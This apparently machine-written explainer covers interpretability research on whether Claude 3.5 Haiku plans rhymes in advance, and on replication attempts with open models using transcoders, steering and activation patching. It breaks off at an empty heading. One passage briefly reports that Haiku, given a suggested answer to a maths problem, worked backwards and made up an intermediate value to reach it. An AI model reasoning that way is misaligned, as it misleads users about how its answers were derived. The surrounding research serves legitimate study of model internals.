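# Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the attempts to replicate it

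## The question and the tools used to answer it

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. The AI company Anthropic released it in October 2024. In March 2025, an Anthropic team published a long study of the model's inner workings, and one of the cases they studied was a rhyming couplet. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

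Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for the second line of a couplet before it wrote any of that line. When they suppressed or replaced those representations, the model wrote a different line leading to a different ending.

The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance was a surprise. Language models are trained to predict the next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark), which doesn't explicitly require planning for the end of a line. The natural guess was that the model wrote word by word and chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the study, says the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

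The guess was shaky, because next-token training does not stop a model from computing things it will only need later. Training traces the error on each token back through every computation that fed into it, including some at earlier tokens. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this route pre-caching. They also describe a second route, circuit sharing, in which a model uses the same parameters at every position, so something it learns because it helps at one position can turn up at another where it has no immediate use. The term pre-caching comes from Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, who contrast it with a "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, that whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. They found little pre-caching in small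 models of the GPT-2 class and more in larger ones. Planning was therefore possible in principle, and perhaps more likely in a model the size of Haiku.

### Improvisation and planning

The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after someone grabs a carrot. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use the same couplet to describe two ways a model could meet both requirements. A model that improvises generates the line token by token and picks a rhyming word only at the final position, whereas a model that plans chooses "rabbit" in advance and picks the words before it so that the line can end with it.

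Improvising and planning can produce the same line, so the poems alone can't show which one the model used. The difference should show up inside the model at the line break, before the second line begins. If the model improvises, information about the sound of "grab it" and about carrots and hunger reaches the last position by separate paths and jointly favours "rabbit" there. Nothing representing "rabbit" at the line break influences the ending. If the model plans, candidate words are active at the line break, and changing them there changes a word several tokens later.

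The position of the intervention therefore matters a great deal, because an intervention next to the rhyme word may just change the output directly. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that such an effect is compatible with improvisation.

"Planning" also covers two separate claims. Forward planning means that an early representation of a later word or rhyme causes the model to produce it. Backward planning means that the model uses that representation to choose earlier words that lead up to the ending. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning a little more loosely, as creating a representation that encodes the goal, and requires causation only for "successful" planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires causation in its basic definition.

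Hanna and Ameisen also show how a model could plan forward without planning backward. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning, but not backward planning, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital was. They contrast this with "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows. In the couplet, backward planning would show in the words "like a starving", which suit "rabbit" but not "habit".

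### Why reading a future word is not enough

The usual tool for finding a coming rhyme in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token, is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from those numbers. A successful prediction doesn't settle whether the model planned the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen complain that most earlier work on hidden planning went little further than this. They give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, although counting in twos requires no plan.

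Real models show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what patching can change. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, a probe at the last token of the prompt could often predict which of the four most common animals was coming (it scored 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers, where 1 is perfect). They then tried activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from a run on another prompt. At that last token, they swapped in the activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal, at every layer at once. If the probe had found a plan, the other animal should have appeared, but it did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched. They concede that a plan made up of several parts might survive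 such a swap, but the probe's success did not establish that there was a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws the same distinction for couplets, between positions where a probe can decode the rhyme and positions where patching redirects it.

### From tokens to features

A causal test needs some way to find the representation of "rabbit" inside the model, and that takes a short tour of the machinery.

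Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens, and the line break is one of them. Each token starts as a vector of numbers that passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately with many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, outputs one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

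Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model finishes processing the line break before the first word of the second line appears. Attention can then use the results throughout that line, which makes the line break a convenient place to store a plan. Lindsey and colleagues also found important information at line breaks and punctuation marks in other tasks.

A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one cannot find the concept "rabbit" by looking for a single neuron. The Anthropic team therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes in full. The CLT's units, called features, often match recognisable concepts, and only a few are active on any given token.

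A feature reads the token's vector at one layer. If it finds a strong enough match, it switches on and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. In symbols:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each feature at that layer is. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The matrix $W_{enc}$ is used to compute feature activations from the token's vector, and $W_{dec}$ is used to compute $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, the CLT's estimate of the real MLP's output, from feature activations. Training pushes the estimate towards the real output and penalises the CLT for using many features at once.

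The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it misses a fair amount of what the MLPs compute.

Researchers name features by looking at snippets of text on which a feature is active and choosing a label such as "rabbit". The labels can be wrong even in easy cases. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature was for sums ending in 5, when it was specifically for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

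### Attribution graphs

Replacing the MLPs with the CLT produces a "replacement model" whose parts mostly have readable labels. On its own, this model only roughly reproduces the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest CLT made the same top prediction as the original on about half of a set of test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, a more exact version made for one prompt at a time. At each layer and token, they add an error node that supplies whatever the CLT failed to reproduce. They also take the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors used to rescale the model's vectors from the original model's run, and hold both fixed. On that prompt, the local replacement model matches the original's activations and outputs exactly.

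Holding these things fixed also makes the arithmetic simple. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

which is the source's activation multiplied by a weight that stays constant for that prompt. All the effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input. If a "rabbit" feature is active at the line break, a researcher can list everything that helped to switch it on and by how much.

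An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likely outputs. To explain why the model produced "rabbit", the researchers compute the effects on that output, then work backwards through the features responsible.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes it. The algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and keeps the smallest set that accounts for roughly 80% of the total influence. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

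Hundreds of nodes may remain, and the researchers sort these by hand into groups they call supernodes. In one prompt about acronyms, they grouped three features that responded to the word "Digital", because all that mattered was that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step but found no method good enough, so the diagrams in the published studies depend heavily on human judgement.

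### Testing a graph on the real model

A graph describes the local replacement model, which is a copy of the original model and can give the same answer by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues tested how far an 18-layer model and its copy diverge by disturbing both in the same way. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

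The graphs also contain error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The attention patterns are fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from the line break to the end of the line, but not why attention took it from there. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They treat each graph as a hypothesis about Haiku.

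To test the hypothesis, the researchers change the relevant features in the real model and observe the effect. This is a form of steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations or subtracting one. They suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, and they inject one by switching on a feature found in another prompt. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and injected "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento".

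Steering does not require a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Maar and colleagues average the activations at the line break over many first lines that rhyme with "pain", then subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". As the model writes, they add the difference to its activation at the line-break token only.

The results of feature interventions need careful interpretation. Setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change the output, and injected features often need far more than their normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to their features capturing only part of the real mechanism. They also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so the reported effects are closer to best cases than to averages.

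Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, adding its contribution again at each one could count the same effect twice. For example, a change at layer 2 may already have altered layer 3. The researchers avoid this with constrained patching. They compute the altered MLP outputs once, in advance, for every layer up to a chosen "intervention layer", fix the outputs at those values, and let the later layers run normally.

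Some of the predicted effects are bound to appear because of how the intervention works. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which makes the word "rabbit" more likely. If the researchers suppress A, B will weaken more or less automatically, because the procedure imposes the same direct effect that the graph recorded. For features before the intervention layer, the agreement is guaranteed, and Lindsey and colleagues call that kind of confirmation trivial. It is more informative if C weakens too. They regard effects on the model's output as their most important evidence, because the procedure does not force Haiku to write "habit" when they suppress "rabbit".

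## What the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku found

The prompt consisted of "A rhyming couplet:", the line about the carrot and a line break. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku choose the most likely token at every step, so "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" was the model's default answer. They then built an attribution graph backwards from the last word, expecting to find that the model had improvised the rhyme.

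### The graph for "rabbit"

Much of the computation that produces "rabbit" happens at the line break between the two lines, called the newline site. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with "eet", "it" and "et". These rhyme-sound features activate features for two words that could end the next line, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, these planned-word features feed into "say rabbit" features, which make the model more likely to output "rabbit".

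A rhyme on "it" alone would also allow "visit" or "limit". The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab", which helps explain why both candidates match "grab it" so closely.

One feature late in the network becomes active just before "rabbit" and makes that word less likely, although it makes the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. The researchers found similar features in other tasks and suspect, but aren't sure, that these features regulate the model's confidence.

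Features for the word "habit" were active even though Haiku didn't write it. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was considering alternatives and not simply predicting its own output. This isn't decisive, because a model that was merely predicting an uncertain ending might also represent more than one possible word.

The graph also partly reflects the researchers' choices, since for this study they tagged certain nodes of interest so that pruning would not remove them. But they settled the feature labels and groupings before measuring the effect of any intervention, which made it harder to fit the labels to the results.

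### Changing the features at the newline site

In the first set of interventions, the researchers changed features only at the newline and measured the probability of the last word. They suppressed the features for the planned words and rhyme sounds and injected features for different ones. They report that these features strongly influenced which word came last.

This is a fairly demanding test of forward planning. The rest of the second line stayed as Haiku had written it, so the last word still followed "His hunger was like a starving", which fits "rabbit" well and "habit" badly. The intervention, made several tokens earlier, had to compete with the influence of those words.

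The rhyme-sound interventions test whether Haiku uses the sound of "grab it" at an earlier step, to find candidate words. If it does, changing the sound features should also change the ending.

One gap in this evidence is that Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during interventions, as they do in the graphs. The changed features can therefore reach the last word only through Haiku's existing attention to the newline site. In an ordinary run, a different plan might also change what the model attends to, and the method doesn't capture that effect.

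The other gap is in the reporting. Jacopin points out that the study gives no numerical steering strength for the poems and no baseline probability for the alternative words, so readers can't tell how strongly the researchers had to steer the model or how much the probability changed. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven", so readers can't work out the strengths from the method. Jacopin also objects that the results rest on a single hand-picked feature per condition, which leaves it unclear how much they would vary with a different feature.

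### Where the intervention works

The researchers then repeated one intervention at each token in turn. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, injected a "green" feature and measured how likely the line was to end in a different word. The "green" feature came from another poem, where it had played the same planning role. Otherwise it is an ordinary word feature, active on "green" in many contexts and even on misspellings. The intervention had an effect only at the newline.

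The lack of an effect at other positions may follow automatically from the method. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only on the newline token, and the team usually suppresses a feature by multiplying its original value. If they did the same here, the values at the other positions simply stayed at zero, so the lack of an effect there is weak evidence about where Haiku keeps its plan.

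The "green" half of the intervention is more informative, because the researchers could add that feature at any position. It worked only at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. If the feature simply pushed the model towards the word "green", one would expect it to work best just before the last word, where its path to the output is shortest. The result suggests that later computations read the line's ending from the newline position and don't use a "green" feature elsewhere for that purpose.

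Jacopin separates three claims that the sweep combines:

- The intervention works at only one position.
- That position is the newline site, well before the rhyme word.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim is weak evidence on its own because, in tests on small open models, even random features tended to have their strongest effect at a single position. The evidence for planning in Haiku comes from the other two claims.

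The sweep covers only one poem and shows where one set of features matters, and the researchers had chosen those features for their role at the newline. It doesn't show that Haiku determines the rhyme entirely at that point. The "say rabbit" features at the end of the line also contribute to the word, and the sweep did not include them.

### The words before the rhyme

None of this shows that the plan affects the rest of the line. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph, for the word "like". In it, the same "rabbit" features at the newline site promoted a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". So the planned word seems to have helped Haiku choose a simile, which gave it a natural way to reach "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit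 "habit".

Anthropic's researchers then repeated their earlier interventions and let Haiku write the whole second line from scratch. They drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word came up, enough that chance alone would shift an estimate by at most four or five percentage points either way. The model restructured the line to reach an ending that matched the intervention. In Anthropic's summary, removing "rabbit" gave a new line ending in "habit", and injecting "green" gave a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

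Haiku often ended the line with "green" and lost the rhyme, even though "grab it" was still in its context and it had been asked for a rhyming couplet. A model that checked the sound again at the end of the line could have rejected "green". Haiku's frequent failure to do so suggests that the content of the newline site can outweigh the rhyme.

The evidence for backward planning is still weaker than the evidence for forward planning, because the change in "like" has another possible explanation. The "rabbit" feature presumably represents the animal as well as the word, so when it is active, an animal comparison becomes more likely anywhere in the line, whether or not the model is trying to end on "rabbit". The graph shows that the "rabbit" features influence "like", which both explanations predict.

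If the feature only sets a topic, the new word should turn up at various places in the rewritten line, or seem tacked on at the end. If Haiku is writing towards the word, the line should lead up to it in grammar and meaning. The published lines mostly seem to fit the second explanation, but this is a reader's judgement on a small number of examples. The study doesn't score how natural the new lines are or compare them with lines Haiku wrote without the intervention.

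Some evidence from outside poetry also supports planning. In the same study, a user gave Haiku a hard maths problem along with a suggested answer. The model worked backwards from that answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, described a smaller example that the team left out of the paper. Asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer", and Olah says that it works backwards from the noun to choose "An". In one respect this is clearer evidence than the couplet, because a general idea of astronomy would not favour "An" over "A". But the plan is only one word long, and Olah gave no experimental details.

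### The test on 25 poems

The results so far come almost entirely from the carrot couplet. For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" and "green" features on a random sample of 25 poems. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

The paper doesn't state the number of cases. Seventy per cent of 25 poems is 17.5, which isn't a whole number, so the researchers probably injected each word into each poem, for 50 trials and 35 successes. On that assumption, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. This interval may be too narrow, because two injections into the same poem are not independent. If both always succeeded or failed together, it would widen to roughly 50% to 84%. Even the lowest of these figures would be a large effect.

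The missing baseline matters less here than in the earlier experiments because few couplets end in "rabbit" or "green" by chance. In the four poems that the researchers print, none of the original lines ends in either word. However, the sample covers only two injected words, so the 70% figure could be quite different for other words.

One of the poems begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Haiku's original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". The model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." with "green" injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." with "rabbit" injected. Both new lines fit the scene. The second keeps the opening word of the original but changes what the moon shines on, so that the line can end with "rabbit".

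Another poem begins "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall". Haiku originally followed this with "Nature's symphony, enchanting us all". The "green" version of the second line was "And all the world is wet and green", and the "rabbit" version was "Soft and slow like a timid hare".

That last line is listed among the successes although it ends in "hare". Perhaps the researchers counted close synonyms or listed it by mistake. If they counted synonyms, the 70% figure uses a slightly looser criterion than the one described. The line also suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal at least as much as the word, which makes the topic explanation harder to dismiss.

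Other samples vary in quality. A poem about "a bot named Claude" continued with "who tried to be helpful and green", where the last word has little to do with the rest. One would expect this if Haiku had written an ordinary line and attached the injected word at the end. The "rabbit" samples look more like backward planning. Three of the four introduce the animal with "like a", a phrase that none of the "green" samples uses. That fits the graph for "like", in which the "rabbit" features promoted comparisons, although four selected successes can't establish a pattern.

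The 25 poems are the study's best evidence that the newline site controls line endings in general, which supports forward planning. The intervention came before the line, and the injected word appeared at the end of it. If the injection had merely made "green" more likely, the word could have appeared immediately or in the middle of the line.

But injecting a plan at the newline site doesn't show that Haiku puts one there itself. Showing that requires finding planned-word features that the model activated on its own, then suppressing them and seeing the ending change. The detailed evidence of this kind comes from the carrot couplet. The two kinds of experiment support each other, but the injection experiment, which used 25 poems, addresses the easier question of what happens when researchers supply the plan.

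### How often Haiku plans

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated, but did not report the number of poems. They offer two explanations for not finding them in the rest. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may lack features for some of the words Haiku planned, or Haiku may not always plan.

It is plausible both that the CLT lacked features for some planned words and that Haiku didn't plan every rhyme. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their CLTs are too small to have a feature for every concept the model knows. "Rabbit" and "green" are common words, and a rarer rhyme word could easily lack a feature. Haiku could also plausibly improvise when an easy rhyme is available, or when the first line leaves the subject of the second open. The feature counts can't separate these possibilities, because either one would leave no planning feature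 to find. A method that changed the whole activation at the newline would not depend on what the CLT had learned.

The couplet is also one of the minority of prompts on which the graphs worked well, which adds to the uncertainty. The researchers call their published cases "existence proofs" and say the selection is certainly biased by what their tools can detect. The couplet can therefore show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often. The one-in-two figure describes only the poems the team examined with this particular CLT.

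In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's announcement, a commenter who appears to be from the team guessed that models plan in this way "much more generally", because it is useful in so many contexts. The commenter gave the example of Python code, where a programmer may write the type of a function's result before the function itself. This is a reasonable argument about what training should reward, but the poetry experiments don't test it.

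The experiments also concern a very simple kind of plan. Haiku seems to represent several candidate words at once, each with its own features. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could represent more complex plans this way, and they leave open how features might combine to do so.

Outsiders can't settle these questions by repeating the work, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and the CLT trained on it are proprietary. Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the position sweep from end to end.

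## Tests on open models using learned features

Several open models, whose parameters anyone can download, now have public sets of learned features. Three studies have used these features to look for rhyme planning. Each intervened on the features it found, as Lindsey and colleagues had done, but none found a rhyme word, planned at the line break, that shaped the next line.

### Two criteria for a plan

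Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The model produced the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." "Habit" rhymes well with "grab it", which raises the question of when the model selected that word.

Their features came from sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild an activation from a small number of features. These autoencoders rebuilt each MLP's output separately. A feature had to meet two criteria to count as part of a plan.

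The first is future-token encoding, which means the feature represents a word the model will write later. To check this, the researchers multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and looked for the later word among the top scores.

The second condition is precursor influence. The researchers subtracted the feature's direction at an early position and let the model continue. The subtraction had to change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output. If a feature points to a word but affects it only at the last moment, they call this improvisation.

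Testing every feature at every token would take about four million runs per prompt, so the researchers started with a smaller set of 20,000 to 30,000 feature-position combinations that could recover at least 60% of the model's prediction on its own. Within that set, they grouped the features that pointed to the same later word and steered each group as a whole.

No group met both criteria at any point in Gemma's line. The researchers then examined the features behind "habit" by hand. Some responded to sounds such as "/et/", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that pointed to "habit" itself mattered only at the last token. This looks like improvisation, as does the line's wording, since "crunchy" follows from the carrot and doesn't prepare for "habit".

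The same method did find planning in the same model on Python problems, which makes the negative result more credible. Nainani and colleagues tested 60 short problems that Gemma could solve, classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. One of the 13 problems was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which in Python means writing a "1" late in the line. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket where it would normally have put a comma, and never wrote the "1".

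Still, this is one poem, and the criteria would miss some kinds of plan. A model that planned forward but not backward would fail them, because they require the words in between to change. A plan held as a sound might fail too, since a feature for "words ending like *grab it*" might not rank "habit" among its top tokens. The autoencoders were also slightly mismatched to the model, because their training data came from the base version of Gemma, before instruction training.

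### How Qwen3 finds its rhymes

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen studied far more couplets and larger models. They tested five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen3, an open model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The study isn't fully independent of the original, because Ameisen works at Anthropic and co-wrote the Haiku study, and Hanna did the work as part of an Anthropic fellowship.

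A larger Qwen3 model wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the test models couldn't rely on recalling famous couplets. Each test model then wrote a second line, which was checked for rhyme against a pronouncing dictionary. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme, while the smallest models mostly failed.

For up to 100 successful couplets per model, the researchers built attribution graphs back from the rhyme word. They used transcoders that each stand in for a single MLP, rather than a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In the larger models the graphs showed a recognisable mechanism. Take the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and "Hope flickers where the shadows laid":

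1. The last word of the first line activates features for its sound, "-ayed", and features that mark the end of a line of verse.
2. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan.
3. Partway through, features for being near the end of a line become active.
4. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features mark the place to look.
5. Attention copies the "-ayed" features into the second line, where they stay active until the model writes a rhyming word.

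Hanna and Ameisen tested the steps by intervening on them. When they suppressed the end-of-line features in the first line, rhyming fell below 20% in every model but the smallest, on couplets that the models had all rhymed before the intervention. Suppressing the near-the-end features in the second line reduced rhyming by about as much. When they boosted those features instead, the rhyme came more than two tokens early, and sometimes the model kept producing rhymes, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

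Sound features in Qwen3 seem to activate words only near the end of the line, whereas similar features in Haiku had already activated candidate words at the newline.

The researchers then tried to replace the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the sound features by −3 and added those of a different couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a large effect, given that the 14B model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 40% comes from couplets that the model had already rhymed and the 60% from all 985 first lines. The rule for picking out sound features also missed many of them, so 40% may be an underestimate.

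Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, and it meets their definition, but it is a weak form of planning. A model that improvises also has to get the rhyme sound from somewhere, most obviously the last word of the first line. Changing the sound features there is much like changing the word in the prompt. The experiment shows where Qwen3 gets its rhyme sound, but a model that chose its rhyme word at the last moment could produce the same result.

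### Whether the new line leads to the new rhyme

The test of backward planning was more demanding. Steering changed the middle of the line, and in the 8B and 14B models the change was larger than ordinary random sampling produced. But the words in the middle could change without helping the model reach its new ending.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the earlier words in a line written under steering helped the model reach the new rhyme. They took two versions of each second line, the original and the steered one, and removed the last word from both. They then gave each version back to the model, steered it towards the new rhyme and let it finish. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have reached that rhyme more easily from that version.

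The models reached the new rhyme about equally often from either version, though the larger models did so slightly more often from the steered line.

In a comparison without steering, the original line led to the original rhyme nearly every time, while the steered line led to it only about 60% of the time. The researchers don't treat this gap as good evidence of backward planning. That seems right, because they had selected couplets that the model rhymed correctly, and this selection more or less guaranteed the original line's near-perfect score.

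The test may also not be sensitive enough to detect a weak effect. Haiku's plan was for a particular word, whereas the target here was a whole rhyme family, and most half-written lines can end in some word that rhymes with "stayed". Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that it is hard to measure how well a line prepares for a set of words. Their result is evidence against strong backward planning in these models, but it doesn't rule out weak backward planning.

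### Planning a few words ahead

Qwen3 plans backward over very short distances. In sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14B model usually wrote "an" before "accountant", and its "accountant" features were active before it wrote the article. Setting those features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected a model's mistakes. The smallest models always wrote "a".

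Most of the 14B model's graphs for its couplets contained only sound features, but a few similarly contained a "say X" feature for a particular word, active before the model reached that word. For example, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such features could shape a phrase by steering with them on fragments of simple children's stories, where no rhyme was needed. In one story, the model originally wrote "She saw a cat and started to follow it". Boosting the "say night" feature changed this to "She saw a cat in the night". Steering with a "dream" feature produced phrases such as "recurring dream". The new words lead naturally to the target, as "in the" does to "night".

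These cases were uncommon even in the 14B model, where only about 10% of the steered outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted the phrase before it. Too much steering made the model output the word where it didn't fit, or output only that word. The researchers suspect that the features work by promoting stock phrases that end in the target word. If so, the model would be planning backward over two or three words, which is quite different from building a whole line around the word "rabbit".

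### Steering small models at the newline

Jacopin tried to repeat the position sweep, the experiment in which an intervention on Haiku worked only at the newline site. He used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3, which range from 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He combined these models with different public CLTs and rhymes to make seven set-ups, and ran them all on a single consumer graphics card.

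He had no tool for building attribution graphs with these CLTs, so he couldn't trace a rhyme back to the features that caused it. Instead, he searched for features whose output direction pointed to words with a given rhyme. This kind of search tends to find features that make the model say a word at once, and could easily miss a feature that stores a word for later.

His prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. In one, the model had to complete a line after "She wandered in the dark about," while he suppressed the features for "-out" and injected one for "around". He repeated this at every token and at eight strengths.

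All seven set-ups had a single effective position, which agrees with the Haiku result. But in six of them it was the last token of the prompt, right next to the rhyme word, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two set-ups, one on Gemma, where the injected word reached a probability of 0.48, and one on Llama, where it reached 0.85. In the other five, the probability never exceeded 0.01.

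The same intervention had no effect at the line breaks. On Gemma, the probability of "around" stayed at about one in twenty million. Jacopin also checked every active feature at the line breaks for signs of the coming rhyme, and found that such signs were no more common there than in the middle of a line. He therefore replicated the finding that one position matters, but not that this position is the newline or that a plan is present at the newline.

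One objection to prompts that stop just before the rhyme is that they leave the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the last line break, steered the models at that point, and had them write the whole final line. The models wrote 8,640 lines across 36 runs.

On one Gemma set-up, the injected word "around" opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without the injection. On Llama it did so in 470 of 540. The rhyme at the end of the line was unaffected. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out.", which rhymes with "about".

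In Haiku, an injected "green" appeared only at the end of the line, whereas in the small models the injected feature made the model output the word immediately. This may reflect how the small models work, or only the kind of feature that Jacopin's search was bound to find.

### Replacing the whole newline activation

Activation patching avoids this problem because it doesn't require features or a choice of strength. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. He copied Gemma's activation at the line break from one poem into the other at every layer, then let the model write the fourth line.

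If Gemma stored its planned rhyme at the line break, patching there should often have made the new line follow the other poem's rhyme. That happened in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of lines that followed their own poem's rhyme was 384 with the patch and 357 without it.

Gemma produced the expected rhyme in only about 28% of the unpatched lines, so the patch could not have redirected most of them. Even so, if Gemma held a plan at the line break, the patch should have redirected far more than 11 lines. Jacopin calculates that the test could have detected a redirection rate of 1.4%.

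The two line-break activations were measurably different, so some information about the preceding word had reached that position, but Gemma didn't use it for the rhyme. The mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3 would explain this well. If the model takes the rhyme directly from the last word of the previous line, patching the line break leaves the source of the rhyme unchanged. Nobody has shown that Gemma works this way, though. The patching test covered only Gemma, and Llama rhymed too rarely on these poems to be worth testing.

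### A replication revised

These results also led Jacopin to reinterpret his earlier work. His April 2026 paper described position sweeps on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the Haiku result. The effective position in those sweeps was already the last token of the prompt. In the September paper, he writes that the sweeps confirmed only the claim about a single position, and that the difference in location had gone unanalysed.

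He also found an error in the earlier code, which computed the CLT's features from the model's vector after the MLP had acted, although the CLT had been trained on the vector from before the MLP. The April analysis had reported three rhyme features as active at the last token of a Gemma prompt. When he computed them from the correct vector, all three were exactly zero.

The steering effects still hold after this correction, but they need a different interpretation. "Suppressing" a feature that isn't active removes nothing from the model and only adds a push in the opposite direction. Jacopin's interventions therefore pushed the output towards one word and away from others just before the model chose a word. They did not test the effect of removing a plan that the model had made itself, which was the central experiment on Haiku.

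The September paper contains some useful warnings about steering experiments in general:

- **Strength:** The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25 across the set-ups, so a single fixed value would have misjudged most of them.
- **Choice of feature:** On one Qwen3 set-up, swapping one injected feature for another raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times.
- **Baselines:** Even that 33,860-fold increase brought the word to a probability of only 0.009, too low to matter in practice.
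- **Measures of success:** On Gemma, steering seemed to raise the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme family from 21 to 38 of 720. Many of those lines had simply used the injected word earlier on. Without them, the count fell from 20 to 4.

The first three apply to the Haiku sweep as well, though less to the test on 25 poems.

### Small models, missed plans or improvisation

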